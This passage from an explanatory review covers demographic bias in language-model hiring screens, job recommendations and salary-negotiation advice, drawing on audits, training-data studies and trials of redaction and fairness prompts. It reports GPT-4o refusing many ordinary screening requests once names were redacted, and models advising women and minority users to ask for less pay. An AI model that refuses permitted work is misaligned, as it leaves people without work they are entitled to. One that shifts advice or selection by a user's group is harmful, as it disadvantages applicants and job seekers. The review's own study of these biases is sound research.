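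This is useful for finding out whose tastes the default list reflects, but it can miss large differences between groups. Suppose a model returns these lists:

| No gender mentioned | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| electrician | electrician | nurse |
| welder | welder | teacher |
| nurse | plumber | receptionist |
| teacher | driver | secretary |
| accountant | mechanic | childcare worker |

Each gendered list shares two jobs with the neutral one, so both similarities are 2/8, or 0.25. SNSR and SNSV are therefore zero, a perfect score, even though the man's and woman's lists have no jobs in common. A model that replaced every item for every group would also score zero.

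FaiRLLM's own results show a milder version of the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested ChatGPT only on music and films, with 20 titles per list. When they mentioned users' physical characteristics, the average similarity of the film lists was 0.533 for one group and 0.540 for another. The resulting SNSR of 0.0075 suggests almost perfect fairness, but about six of the 20 films had changed for each group. For race, the similarities ranged from 0.33 to 0.49, and SNSR was 0.17.

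Rotar and colleagues applied the measures to job recommendations from three small models, using application histories from the job site CareerBuilder. They replaced "this user" in the prompt with a pronoun or a role that suggested age, such as "a college student" or "a senior citizen". Without an instruction to be fair, SNSR based on Jaccard was between 0.06 and 0.11 for gender and between 0.35 and 0.57 for age. The models treated the age roles much less evenly than the pronouns. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since a college student may want different work from a senior citizen with the same history.

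In a parallel test on news, Rotar and colleagues got age scores close to zero because almost none of the items matched the neutral list for any group. They point out that this does not make the recommendations fair. They also note that exact matching treats two titles for the same job as different, and they add a measure that compares meanings.

A study of job recommendations should therefore report the average similarity alongside SNSR, compare the groups' lists directly, and establish whether the changes make anyone worse off. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a different list may reflect a real difference in preferences. According to this survey, *CFaiRLLM* (2024) addresses the problem by comparing how much different groups benefit from their recommendations, but the result depends on how well the researchers can estimate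 what users want.

FairWork, a 2025 framework for testing job recommenders, uses standards closer to those in hiring. Ma and colleagues list its measures as statistical parity (equal selection rates), equal opportunity (equal true positive rates) and the difference in positive predictive value (equal precision). Unlike list similarity, equal opportunity and equal precision require someone to decide which jobs are suitable. As in screening, the measures also conflict when base rates differ between groups.

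All of these group averages can hide unfairness to individuals. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) compared group and individual fairness measures on three datasets and found that recommendations could be very fair to groups but very unfair to individuals.

### How much pay to ask for

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment on career advice, two studies of salary negotiation with 86,000 queries in total. The first study used 6,000 open-ended requests modelled on what professionals had typed into an AI negotiation coach during executive courses. The users described themselves as women or men aged 35 or 45 negotiating for a job as a marketing manager, IT manager or management consultant. The recommended salary was higher for men in all six combinations of age and job, by an average of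 $2,408.

In the second study, Born and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and sent 20,000 queries to each of four models. They signalled gender only through first names and pronouns, and gave men and women the same qualifications and experience. All four models recommended higher salaries to men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. It averaged $5,820 across these two models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but would average about $2,500 without Claude Sonnet 4.6. The direction of the gap is therefore much better established than its typical size, as Born and colleagues stress.

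The models also gave men a wider range to negotiate within. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the range was $60,596 wide for men and $53,704 wide for women. Men's higher targets may explain some of this difference.

Even the smallest gap could matter if it carried over into pay. With raises of 3% a year, someone who starts on $1,594 less earns about $18,000 less in total over ten years. But Born and colleagues did not test whether users follow the advice, and employers may not agree to the pay users ask for.

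Earlier models gave similar advice. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked four models what salary a junior or senior specialist in Denver should request in each of five fields. The users stated their sex, ethnicity or migrant status, and each model answered every version 30 times. Of 400 comparisons between groups, 111 were statistically significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance. When the recommendations differed, they were often substantially lower for women than for men, and lower for Black and Hispanic users. Among migrants, users described as expatriates tended to receive higher figures and those described as refugees lower ones.

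Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found the opposite result for gender. They added a salary question to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots, then gave these to Llama3 70B and Qwen3 32B. The question specified the job, company, location, education and experience, but not the user's identity. The models recommended higher salaries to women than to men, and lower salaries to non-white users than to white users.

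The differences were at most several hundred dollars, far less than those in Born and colleagues' second study. They are also harder to attribute to identity, because men and women in the dataset had different conversations, and both their topics and their writing style could have affected the answers. This method is closer to ordinary use than stating a gender, but it is less convincing than a paired test because the requests are not exactly matched. It is reasonable to conclude that current models tend to advise women to ask for less when a name or statement makes their gender clear. The effect is much less certain when the only cue is how a user writes.

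### What else to negotiate

Born and colleagues used the first study's open-ended answers to list 25 terms of a job offer that a candidate could negotiate. In the second study, each model ranked all 25 for every candidate.

The odds ratios below compare the rankings for women and men. A ratio above 1 means that the models tended to rank a term higher for women than for men. As a rough guide to the size of each effect, the last column shows a term's chance of reaching the top half of a woman's ranking if it had a 50% chance of reaching the top half of a man's.

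| Term | Odds ratio | Chance for a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | 70% |
| Parental leave | 2.26 | 69% |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 | 62% |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 | 60% |
| Salary increases | 0.75 | 43% |
| Severance package | 0.73 | 42% |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 | 39% |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 | 38% |

Ten terms ranked significantly higher for women and 14 for men. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference. The open-ended answers in the first study had followed the same pattern. Standard benefits such as health insurance appeared about equally often for both sexes, but 80% of mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89% of mentions of client engagement were in advice to men.

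To test whether this pattern follows traditional gender roles, Born and colleagues asked 500 US adults to rate each term from −10 (strongly associated with a breadwinner) to +10 (strongly associated with a caregiver). They then compared these ratings with how much more important the models had made each term for men than for women. The rank correlation was −0.71 (95% confidence interval −0.86 to −0.45), meaning that the models generally ranked the terms people associated with caregiving lower for men than for women. The relationship appeared in all four models.

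The correlation makes it unlikely that the models' priorities were arbitrary, but it does not show that the models relied on a stereotype. Women may on average value some of the same terms more highly, which would also produce a correlation. The ratings came only from Americans, and people in other countries may associate the same terms with different roles.

### Why the same model can favour women and advise them to ask for less

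The direction of gender bias depends on the task, even within the same model. Llama-3.3-70B accepted women's profiles slightly more often than men's in Gao and colleagues' screening audit, but recommended lower salaries to women in Born and colleagues' experiment. Sorokovikova and colleagues found a similar contrast within one study. They told models that the user was male or female, then asked whether the user's answer to a multiple-choice question was correct. Where the difference was significant, the models accepted women's answers more often, even when the answers were wrong.

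The cause of this gap is still unknown. Post-training may have taught models not to disadvantage women in judgements that resemble hiring decisions, but not in advice that looks helpful. Born and colleagues note that developers' safeguards mainly address overt discrimination. Their experiment could not determine whether the gap came from pretraining, post-training, hidden instructions or the way the models choose words.

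Another possibility is that a model answers a salary question by predicting what the user is likely to earn. Women earn less on average, so an accurate prediction would be lower for them, whereas deciding whether to interview someone does not require a pay estimate. Salinas and colleagues' results are slight evidence against this explanation, because ChatGPT gave men and women nearly equal pay figures. But they tested a much older model and asked for average pay, not a negotiating target.

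A model could also be giving each user the advice it predicts they will like. Born and colleagues say their human ratings are consistent with this explanation but their design cannot establish it. Or the model might rate women as less expert than men. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that details such as gender or race can shift a model's internal estimate of a user's expertise, but does not test whether this changes salary advice.

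A distinction in *JobFair*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, suggests how to narrow these explanations down. Statistical bias shrinks as a model learns more about the applicant, while taste-based bias does not. Born and colleagues deliberately gave the models little information in their first study, so repeating the request with a full work history and stated priorities would show how much of the gap comes from guessing. Guessing probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the models in Keita and colleagues' study estimated lower salaries for women even from complete résumés.

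Researchers have traced the cause of gender gaps more closely on ordinary job boards than in language models. *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, the Chinese audit, found that the gaps came mainly from matching the content of advertisements to the gender stated in a résumé. Users' clicks and recruiters' reactions contributed relatively little. It is unknown whether language models work in a similar way.

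### Preferences assumed from a name

Advice can differ between users and still be fair. Every term on Born and colleagues' list is reasonable to ask for, but some users want parental leave more than stock options, and an adviser who recognises this helps them more than one who gives everybody the same list. If women value flexibility more on average, ranking it higher for them could make the advice useful to more people, particularly when the model has little other information about them.

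However, the users in the experiment had not mentioned children, caring responsibilities or what they wanted from the job. The models assumed different priorities based on a name and pronouns. Born and colleagues call this statistical discrimination even if the group averages are accurate, because it treats an individual as a typical member of a group. They add that preferences partly reflect the choices people expect to have. They cite research in which men and women differed less in their wish for family-friendly terms once they understood the long-term cost in pay.

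The argument from preferences is also much weaker for salary than for the other terms. Few people would rather be paid less for the same job under the same conditions. A lower target might make sense for a woman who would trade pay for flexibility, or who expects the employer to react badly to a high demand. But the model would need to have information showing that this applied to her, and it should explain the trade-off instead of just giving her a lower number.

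When the model doesn't know what matters most to the user, it can ask. One question would let it personalise the ranking without guessing from gender, and it could base the salary target on the job and qualifications alone. This would help men too. A model that ranks parental leave lower because of a user's name poorly serves a father who hopes to spend a few months at home with a new baby.

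## Evidence from training data and model internals

Audits can show that a model treats groups differently, but not how it came to do so. To find out, researchers study the model's training data, compare the model before and after a stage of training, and measure its internal activity as it processes an application.

### How training data can lead to unequal outputs

The general text used in pretraining is one source of unequal treatment. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) with pairs of sentences, such as one describing Italy as full of lazy people and another describing it as full of diligent people. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was still learning basic language skills.

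They then measured how strongly the training text links the words in each sentence, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) P(*y*))].

This measure is zero if two words occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they occur together more often. Untrained models showed no relation between these links and their preferences. From step 2,000 of training onwards, the models tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly when its words were more closely linked in the text. *How far can bias go?* (2024) found a similar pattern for jobs. The share of women in each occupation in a base model's output closely followed the share in its pretraining text, but was lower still.

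Models can also learn bias from past decisions, when developers train a screener on recruiters' choices or a recommender on users' clicks. Suppose recruiters interviewed 20% of male applicants and 12% of equally qualified women. A model trained to predict their decisions will be most accurate if it gives a lower score to résumés that mention a women's chess club, even if its input doesn't include the applicant's sex.

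Post-training can also introduce bias. Example answers can directly teach a model to treat groups differently. Human preferences usually affect it through a reward model, a separate model that learns from people's choices to score answers. Developers then train the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can reward harmful stereotypes. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading reward models gave higher scores to text that contradicts stereotypes about race and religion, but also to text that confirms stereotypes about gender and profession.

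A biased reward model does not always produce a biased language model. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that a reward model scored identical answers about 0.24 points higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. But GRPO, a common training method, only compares answers to the same prompt, so a bonus that applies to every answer cancels out. The reward model also gave a smaller bonus to answers scored under the prompt they were written for, 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. This second bonus could matter more because it might reward a language model for answering the two groups differently.

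### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known example of software that learned bias from past records is a recruiting tool that Amazon began building in 2014. Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that the team built 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models learned to recognise some 50,000 terms from résumés the company received over ten years, mostly from men.

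By 2015, Amazon had realised that the tool's ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool penalised the word "women's", downgraded graduates of two women's colleges, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the tool neutral to the terms it had found, but the models could still have used other terms as proxies for sex.

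Dastin's report does not make clear what the models learned to predict. If they learned to predict past hiring decisions, they may have reproduced recruiters' preferences. If they selected résumés that resembled earlier ones, the bias could have arisen because a large majority of past applicants were men, even if every recruiter had been fair.

Besides being biased, Amazon's recruiting tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon had disbanded the team working on it by early 2017. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

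### Twenty-nine models and 177 occupations

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) studied how post-training changes hiring decisions. They tested 20 instruction-following models and nine base models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates from government data on the education, experience and skills the job requires, and used GPT-4o to help turn these profiles into résumés. Each résumé had eight versions, which explicitly stated the candidate's gender, race (Black or white) and whether they reported a disability. Each model then made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications.

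To separate the effect of identity from that of qualifications, Wang and colleagues fitted this equation to the choices between candidates *i* and *j*:

log [P(select *i*) / P(select *j*)] = Σ β_*d* (*d*_*i* − *d*_*j*) + effects of qualifications and position.

The sum runs over the three characteristics *d*. For gender, *d* is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. If a woman and a man are otherwise identical, all the other differences are zero, so β for gender is the logarithm of the ratio of her chance of selection to his. This log discrimination ratio is zero when both have the same chance and positive when the woman has the higher chance.

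The table shows the results for the instruction-following models. The last column converts each ratio into a candidate's chance of being chosen over an otherwise identical candidate from the comparison group.

| Candidate | Log discrimination ratio | Ratio of selection rates | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, against a man | +0.119 | 1.13 | 53.0% |
| Black, against white | +0.079 | 1.08 | 52.0% |
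| Disabled, against non-disabled | −0.066 | 0.94 | 48.3% |

The models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. In a choice between a woman and a man, a 13% advantage means that the woman is selected only 53 times out of 100 and the man 47. Every instruction-following model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. The effect of disability was less consistent, and some models favoured disabled candidates.

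Human employers show a different pattern. Wang and colleagues cite a review of 169 field experiments in which employers responded positively to Black applicants 32% less often than to white ones, and to disabled applicants 41% less often than to non-disabled ones. For race, the difference in direction between models and employers is more informative than the difference in size, because only the models faced a forced choice. Estimates for employers also vary widely, and Kline and colleagues' large US experiment found a racial gap of only about 8%.

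### What ten matched pairs can establish

To isolate the effect of post-training, Wang and colleagues compared ten instruction-following models from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families with their base versions. The two models in each pair share an architecture and, with one exception, the same pretraining, so differences between them must come from post-training. The exception is Llama 3.3 70B, which they compared with the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. Gao and colleagues had suspected post-training after comparing models from different years. Wang and colleagues' comparison is better evidence, but it cannot show which part of post-training was responsible.

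In these pairs, post-training increased the log discrimination ratio by 396% for women and 413% for Black candidates, and the disability penalty by 152%. The percentages are high because the base models' effects were close to zero.

| Candidate | Chance in base models | Chance after post-training | Effect in years of education, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, against a man | 50.6% | 53.2% | +1.2, +1.3 |
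| Black, against white | 50.5% | 52.4% | +0.9, +1.0 |
| Disabled, against non-disabled | 49.1% | 47.8% | −1.6, −0.9 |

Base models also gave little weight to qualifications. Post-training increased the weight of education, experience, grades and skills by 235% to 352%. A model that chooses almost at random will show little bias, even if it has learned biased associations.

The last column of the table therefore divides each group's effect by the effect of one year of education. By this measure, the advantages for women and Black candidates hardly changed, and the disability penalty fell by almost half. The exact ratios are uncertain because education had so little effect in the base models, but the changes were in the same direction relative to each of the other four qualifications. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew somewhat, and the disability penalty shrank.

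After post-training, a disabled applicant's chance of being selected over an equally qualified rival falls from 49.1% to 47.8%. But much of this change comes from post-training making the models respond more strongly to everything on the résumé, so it is weak evidence that post-training taught them a new prejudice.

### Higher returns to credentials and missing information

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models' choices resemble statistical discrimination as economists describe it, in which an employer uses group membership to guess at abilities that the application doesn't fully reveal. In a simple version of the theory, the employer's estimate of an applicant's ability is

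(1 − γ) × μ + γ × *s*,

where *s* is the ability that the résumé suggests, μ is the average that the employer expects from the applicant's group, and γ is how reliable the employer considers the résumé, from 0 to 1.

Suppose an employer expects an average of 60 from group A and 50 from group B, and an applicant from each group has a résumé that suggests 80. If γ, the weight given to the résumé, is 0.5, the estimates are 70 and 65. Without résumés, the employer can rely only on the group averages, and the gap doubles from five points to ten. If the employer considers résumés from group B more reliable and uses a γ of 0.8 for that group alone, the group B applicant's estimate rises to 74, above the group A applicant's 70. Employers may also reward a credential more in group B if they think its members had to overcome more to earn it.

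The models gave more weight to some credentials when the candidate was a woman, Black or disabled. An increase of one standard deviation in general skills raised the odds of selection by 21% for a white man without a disability, and by 36% to 39% for candidates who differed from him in only one of gender, race or disability. Each year of work experience also helped women and Black candidates more than it helped him, but it helped disabled candidates slightly less.

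Wang and colleagues examined the effect of missing information by looking at candidates without work experience, whose résumés also lacked information about general skills, which appeared only in the job descriptions. For these candidates, women's log advantage fell from 0.136 to 0.096, and the disability penalty grew from 0.072 to 0.121. The Black advantage also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant across all instruction-following models. In the matched pairs, post-training moved all three groups significantly in this direction.

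The theory only partly fits these results. An employer who expected less of women would favour men most when the résumé reveals least, yet the models still favoured women even among candidates without experience, and the "penalty" for these women was only a smaller advantage. Any guess about ability based on group membership was also wrong within the experiment, because every résumé appeared under all eight identities. Wang and colleagues leave open whether such guesses would be accurate for real applicants.

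The two mechanisms also do not explain the disability penalty. For a candidate with average qualifications, the change in returns after post-training was worth +0.140 for women, +0.061 for Black candidates and +0.037 for disabled candidates on the log scale. Missing information subtracted only 0.011 to 0.015 per group. Together, the mechanisms would have slightly helped disabled candidates, but the total effect of post-training on them was −0.053, so something unrelated to their qualifications must account for the difference.

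### Group mentions in Olmo 3's training data

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their study whose developers have published all of it. They had language models classify each of the 110,295 safety examples among the example answers used in post-training. Human reviewers agreed with at least 98% of the classifications.

Disability appeared in 4.6% of the safety examples, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. The differences were larger among examples about how people perceive or treat a group, where disability appeared 22% less often than gender and 33% less often than race. Among examples that argue for a group's equality, disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. Wang and colleagues suggest that these differences are why post-training helped women and Black candidates but not disabled candidates.

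This is plausible, but a comparison of three groups in one model family is weak evidence. The counts also don't predict the order of the other two groups, since race had more examples about treatment and equality than gender did, but women had the larger advantage in hiring. Safety examples make up only about 5% of the collection, and the study did not count mentions in the preference data that Olmo 3's developers used later.

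In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) found a shift toward female characters that counts of gendered words in the training data could not explain. They had the 7B version of Olmo 3 write stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. After training on example answers, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.31 times those of the base model. They rose to 2.77 times after training on preferences and 3.14 times after training with checkable rewards, though the estimates for the three stages overlap. In the example answers, however, female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were linked to men.

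### Measuring the decision layer by layer

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every piece of the text as a list of numbers, called an activation. Wang and colleagues used activations to measure where in Olmo-3-32B a candidate's identity starts to affect the choice:

1. They gave the model two candidates, both described as white men without a disability, and recorded the activation at the end of the prompt in every layer.
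2. They changed one label for the first candidate, for example to "disabled", and recorded the activations again.
3. They measured how far the change had moved each activation towards the answer "1" (the first candidate) and away from "2".
4. They averaged the results over 1,770 pairs of candidates and subtracted the base model's average from the instruction-following model's.

The differences were close to zero in the early layers. By the final layer, post-training had shifted the choice towards women (+0.267) and Black candidates (+0.440) and away from disabled candidates (−0.083). Averaged over all layers, all three shifts were positive, but the shift for disability was only slightly so and was the smallest. Disability also had the least favourable average in two other models, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-72B.

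These measurements do not identify a cause. The model's answer depends directly on the final layer's activation, so a negative shift there adds little to the finding that the model chooses disabled candidates less often. Earlier layers may show where in the model the difference arises, but not which training examples produced it.

Demographic differences inside a model also do not always affect its decisions. In three small models, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* found that the internal estimate of a candidate's expertise varied by race and gender, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. The estimate can still influence decisions, since artificially lowering it reduced the share of candidates Gemma-2-9B recommended hiring from 78% to 53%. (Developers have tried similar edits to reduce bias.) In Llama-3-8B, however, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores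 than accepted ones, so a gap in such a score does not show whom the model will favour.

### Conflicting evidence about post-training

A second comparison of base and post-trained models only partly agrees with the first. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten pairs, nearly all different from those of Wang and colleagues, on 76 occupations that usually require a degree. The models chose between two candidates whose names signalled race and gender and whose graduation years signalled age. As in the first study, post-training made the models respond more strongly to qualifications.

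Post-training changed selection rates by race and gender only slightly, and the changes depended on a few models. It raised the selection rate of Black candidates by 1.5 percentage points relative to white candidates, but this effect disappeared when Gemma 3 and Granite 4 were excluded. The base versions of those two models had penalised Black candidates by about seven points, and post-training removed most or all of that penalty. Post-training also shifted selection towards women by 1.1 points, or 0.5 when Nemotron Nano 3 was excluded.

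The effect on age was larger and more consistent. Post-training lowered the selection rate of candidates over 45 by 3.6 points relative to those under 35, with eight of the ten models shifting in this direction. In Olmo 3, the age penalty doubled from 5 to 10 points after training on example answers and then barely changed. These results are some of the first evidence on age. Agreement among the models also matters. In 20.1% of cases involving older candidates, at least nine of the ten post-trained models usually rejected the candidate, compared with 14.5% of cases involving younger ones.

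The two studies got different results even for the same model, Olmo 3. In Bone and colleagues' test, its small preference for Black names vanished after post-training, but Wang and colleagues found that post-training shifted the 32B version towards Black candidates. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues stated each candidate's race, while Bone and colleagues only implied it through a name. Post-training may teach a model to respond to an explicit label without changing how it responds to names.

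Yahia and colleagues dispute that post-training has the most influence. In their tests, stereotypes learned early in pretraining remained mostly stable through post-training, so they conclude that developers need to intervene during pretraining. But they measured which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability, which is a different task from choosing whom to interview. A model could keep an association between men and engineering and still learn to favour women when it screens engineers. Gadhia and colleagues found something similar in Olmo 3, which wrote about women more often after post-training but still made nearly all its carpenters men.

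A stronger way to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training is to swap the post-training data between models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) did this with two base models and two sets of example answers, training every combination three times to allow for chance. The study measured 32 cognitive biases, such as a preference for a treatment with "90% survival" over one with "10% mortality". Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same example answers. The study did not test hiring, but a similar experiment could test the explanation for the disability penalty. Researchers would train copies of one base model on sets of examples that differ only in how much they discuss disability, then compare the copies' hiring decisions.

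## Trials of hiding identity and instructing models to be fair

Employers who buy access to a language model usually cannot change its training, but they control the prompt. To reduce bias, they can remove names and other identifying details before the model reads an application, or leave the details in and instruct the model to disregard them. Job seekers can do the same in their own requests.

### Removing the name

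Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, compared the two remedies in Japanese. They converted 60 US résumés into the standard Japanese format and had five models score each one from 1 to 10 under 12 male and 12 female names. With no remedy, the models scored women 0.162 points higher than men with the same résumé. An instruction to disregard the candidate's name and gender lowered this advantage by only 0.023 points, which could be chance. Replacing the name with a placeholder lowered it by 0.135 points, from 0.139 to almost zero. (This second comparison leaves out GPT-4o, which had shown the strongest preference for women.)

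The placeholder was certain to work in this experiment because the male and female versions differed only in the name. With the name removed they were identical, so any remaining difference in scores was noise. Even at a temperature of zero, the models gave the two identical prompts different scores 17% of the time. The experiment shows that the name caused the gap in these résumés, but real applications contain other cues to gender.

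Redaction can also lead a model to refuse requests. GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety training or filters. An employer who automates redaction needs to check that the model still assesses every applicant.

### What the rest of a résumé reveals

Gaebler and colleagues had shown that a simple statistical model could predict race and gender from real applications without names. Two experiments from 2026 tested which details let language models do the same.

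Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, started with 100 nameless résumés for real jobs in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or white man or woman. For example, volunteering at a mosque suggested a Malay applicant, and baking suggested a woman. They then measured how well language models could guess each applicant's ethnicity and gender. They used the F1 score, which combines how many members of a group the model finds with how often its guesses are right, and has a maximum of 1. The models scored 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender.

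Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from languages alone, but could not infer gender from them. Each of the other details was only a weak clue to gender, but adding them raised its F1 score from 0.47 with languages only to 0.77 with activities, 0.86 with volunteering as well, and 0.98 with hobbies too.

Employers can easily delete a language field. Chen and Xiao point out that Tan and colleagues never tested the other details without languages, and so could not tell whether deleting the field would hide ethnicity. In Chen and Xiao's experiment, all 620 résumés listed English as the only language. The versions differed only in an added section on activities and interests, which contained explicit, moderate or faint cues to ethnic background. This time the nine models read one résumé at a time, without a job description, and either named the applicant's background or answered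 that they could not determine it.

The models named the intended background in 75.7% of cases overall. They were right every time with explicit cues, while with faint cues their accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%, depending on the model. The overall figure depends on the mix of strong and faint cues that Chen and Xiao chose, so it does not measure how often a model could identify a typical applicant. The results still show that deleting names and languages is not enough when the remaining text contains clear cues.

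Software can find a name or a language field by rule, but clues to identity in ordinary sentences are much harder to remove. Deleting the whole section on activities may also remove information relevant to the job. For example, an applicant who has run a volunteer programme for five years has probably learned to manage people.

### Inferring a group and acting on it

In a recovery test, the researcher asks the model to guess an applicant's group. A model that can do this may still ignore the group when it scores the résumé, since the screening prompt doesn't request a guess.

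Chen and Xiao ran both tests on the same résumés and found little connection between the results. The models could usually tell the backgrounds apart but gave minority and Anglo versions almost the same scores. Their yes/no test is less informative because every base résumé met all of the job's mandatory requirements and most of the models shortlisted everyone, leaving almost no room for a difference.

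Tan and colleagues did find unequal outcomes. Eighteen models compared each version with the original résumé, which had no additional section, and could declare a tie. The gap in win rates between the most and least successful groups averaged 6.5 percentage points. In a second test, the models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers counted how often each group had a top score for the job. The average gap was 6.3 points. Chinese men did best in both tests. Indian applicants did worst in the direct comparisons, and Malay women in the scoring.

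The models' scores also changed with the added details in ways that had little to do with group. If the models had ignored hobbies and languages, all versions of a résumé would have scored the same, and every group would have tied for the top score for every job. On average, a group got the top score for only about 30% of jobs. This instability was much larger than the gap between groups.

Unequal scores do not prove that a model inferred anyone's ethnicity or gender. Robotics clubs are more common among men than baking is, but a model might rate them higher only because they suggest technical interest. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the Chinese-associated version still won most often in all four models when the versions differed only in the languages listed. None of the advertisements required a particular language, but an employer in Singapore might value Mandarin, so the models may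 have favored that version for the language skill.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides better evidence that a model can infer race and act on it. The researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). Models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. The gap shrank when the researchers edited the models' internal representation of race, which they had located using separate texts that mentioned no colleges. This edit should have made little difference if the models had been responding only to the colleges' academic reputation.

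### When a model rewrites the résumé

Identity can also leak into a résumé when a language model writes or restructures it. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, combined each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching service with 40 German and Turkish names and had models write a résumé for every combination. They then deleted the names and converted gendered job titles to a common form, such as changing *Beraterin* (a female consultant) to *Berater*.

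They then trained a simple classifier to predict the gender of the deleted name from word frequencies, using different profiles for training and testing. It was right 82.5% of the time for résumés written by GPT-4o-mini, 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67.0% for a small Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing. Ethnicity was barely predictable, with accuracies of 50% to 52% for the same three models.

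The most useful clue to an applicant's gender was the gender-neutral word *Fachkraft* ("specialist"), which all three models used more often when the applicant had a woman's name. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use the gendered equivalent, *Fachmann*. The researchers had merged *Fachmann* with the female form, *Fachfrau*, but not with *Fachkraft*, so the choice of word still indicated the applicant's gender. Merging all three words would remove this clue but not necessarily others.

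Leininger and colleagues stress that such leakage is not in itself discrimination, and they did not test whether a screener would treat the two sets of résumés differently. Their result is still a reason why employers should remove names before a language model processes the résumés. In a pipeline like the one Yashwant and colleagues describe, a model first converts each résumé into a common structure. If the employer deletes the name only after that step, the model's wording may already reflect the applicant's gender. For the same reason, applicants who use a model to write a résumé can leave out their name and add it afterwards.

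### Early success with fairness instructions

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) is a major source of the idea that an instruction can largely remove bias. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, used a language model to help write 70 yes/no decisions, including loans, visas and two job offers. They made a version of each decision for every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, then gave all 9,450 versions to Claude 2.0.

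They measured discrimination on the log-odds scale. If *p* is the probability of a yes for one group and *p*₀ the probability for a 60-year-old white man, the group's score is

log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] − log [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)].

A score of zero means equal treatment. If the white man has a 50% chance of a yes, a score of 1 means the other person has a 73% chance. This scale can reveal a preference even when both people would get a yes. Without any instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and all four non-white groups, and it disfavoured older people. The racial preferences were smaller when a name implied the person's race than when the prompt stated it.

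Tamkin and colleagues then added different instructions to the prompt. Two of the best told the model that discrimination is illegal, or that it had received the demographic details only through a technical quirk and should decide as if they were missing. Each brought the average score down to about 0.15, equivalent to a 54% chance against 50%. The new decisions had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones, so the model had not simply started to give everyone the same answer. (A perfect correlation would not have been desirable, since the original decisions included the bias.)

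The profiles were only a paragraph long, and Tamkin and colleagues warned that longer documents such as résumés might change the result. They also did not consider good performance on their test sufficient reason to use a model for such decisions.

### Adding a real company to the prompt

Karvonen and Marks tested whether such instructions still work in prompts closer to those an employer might write. They used real information technology résumés and changed the names to signal race and gender. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions: a short legal reminder, a longer warning from Tamkin and colleagues, a request to check for hidden assumptions, or a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

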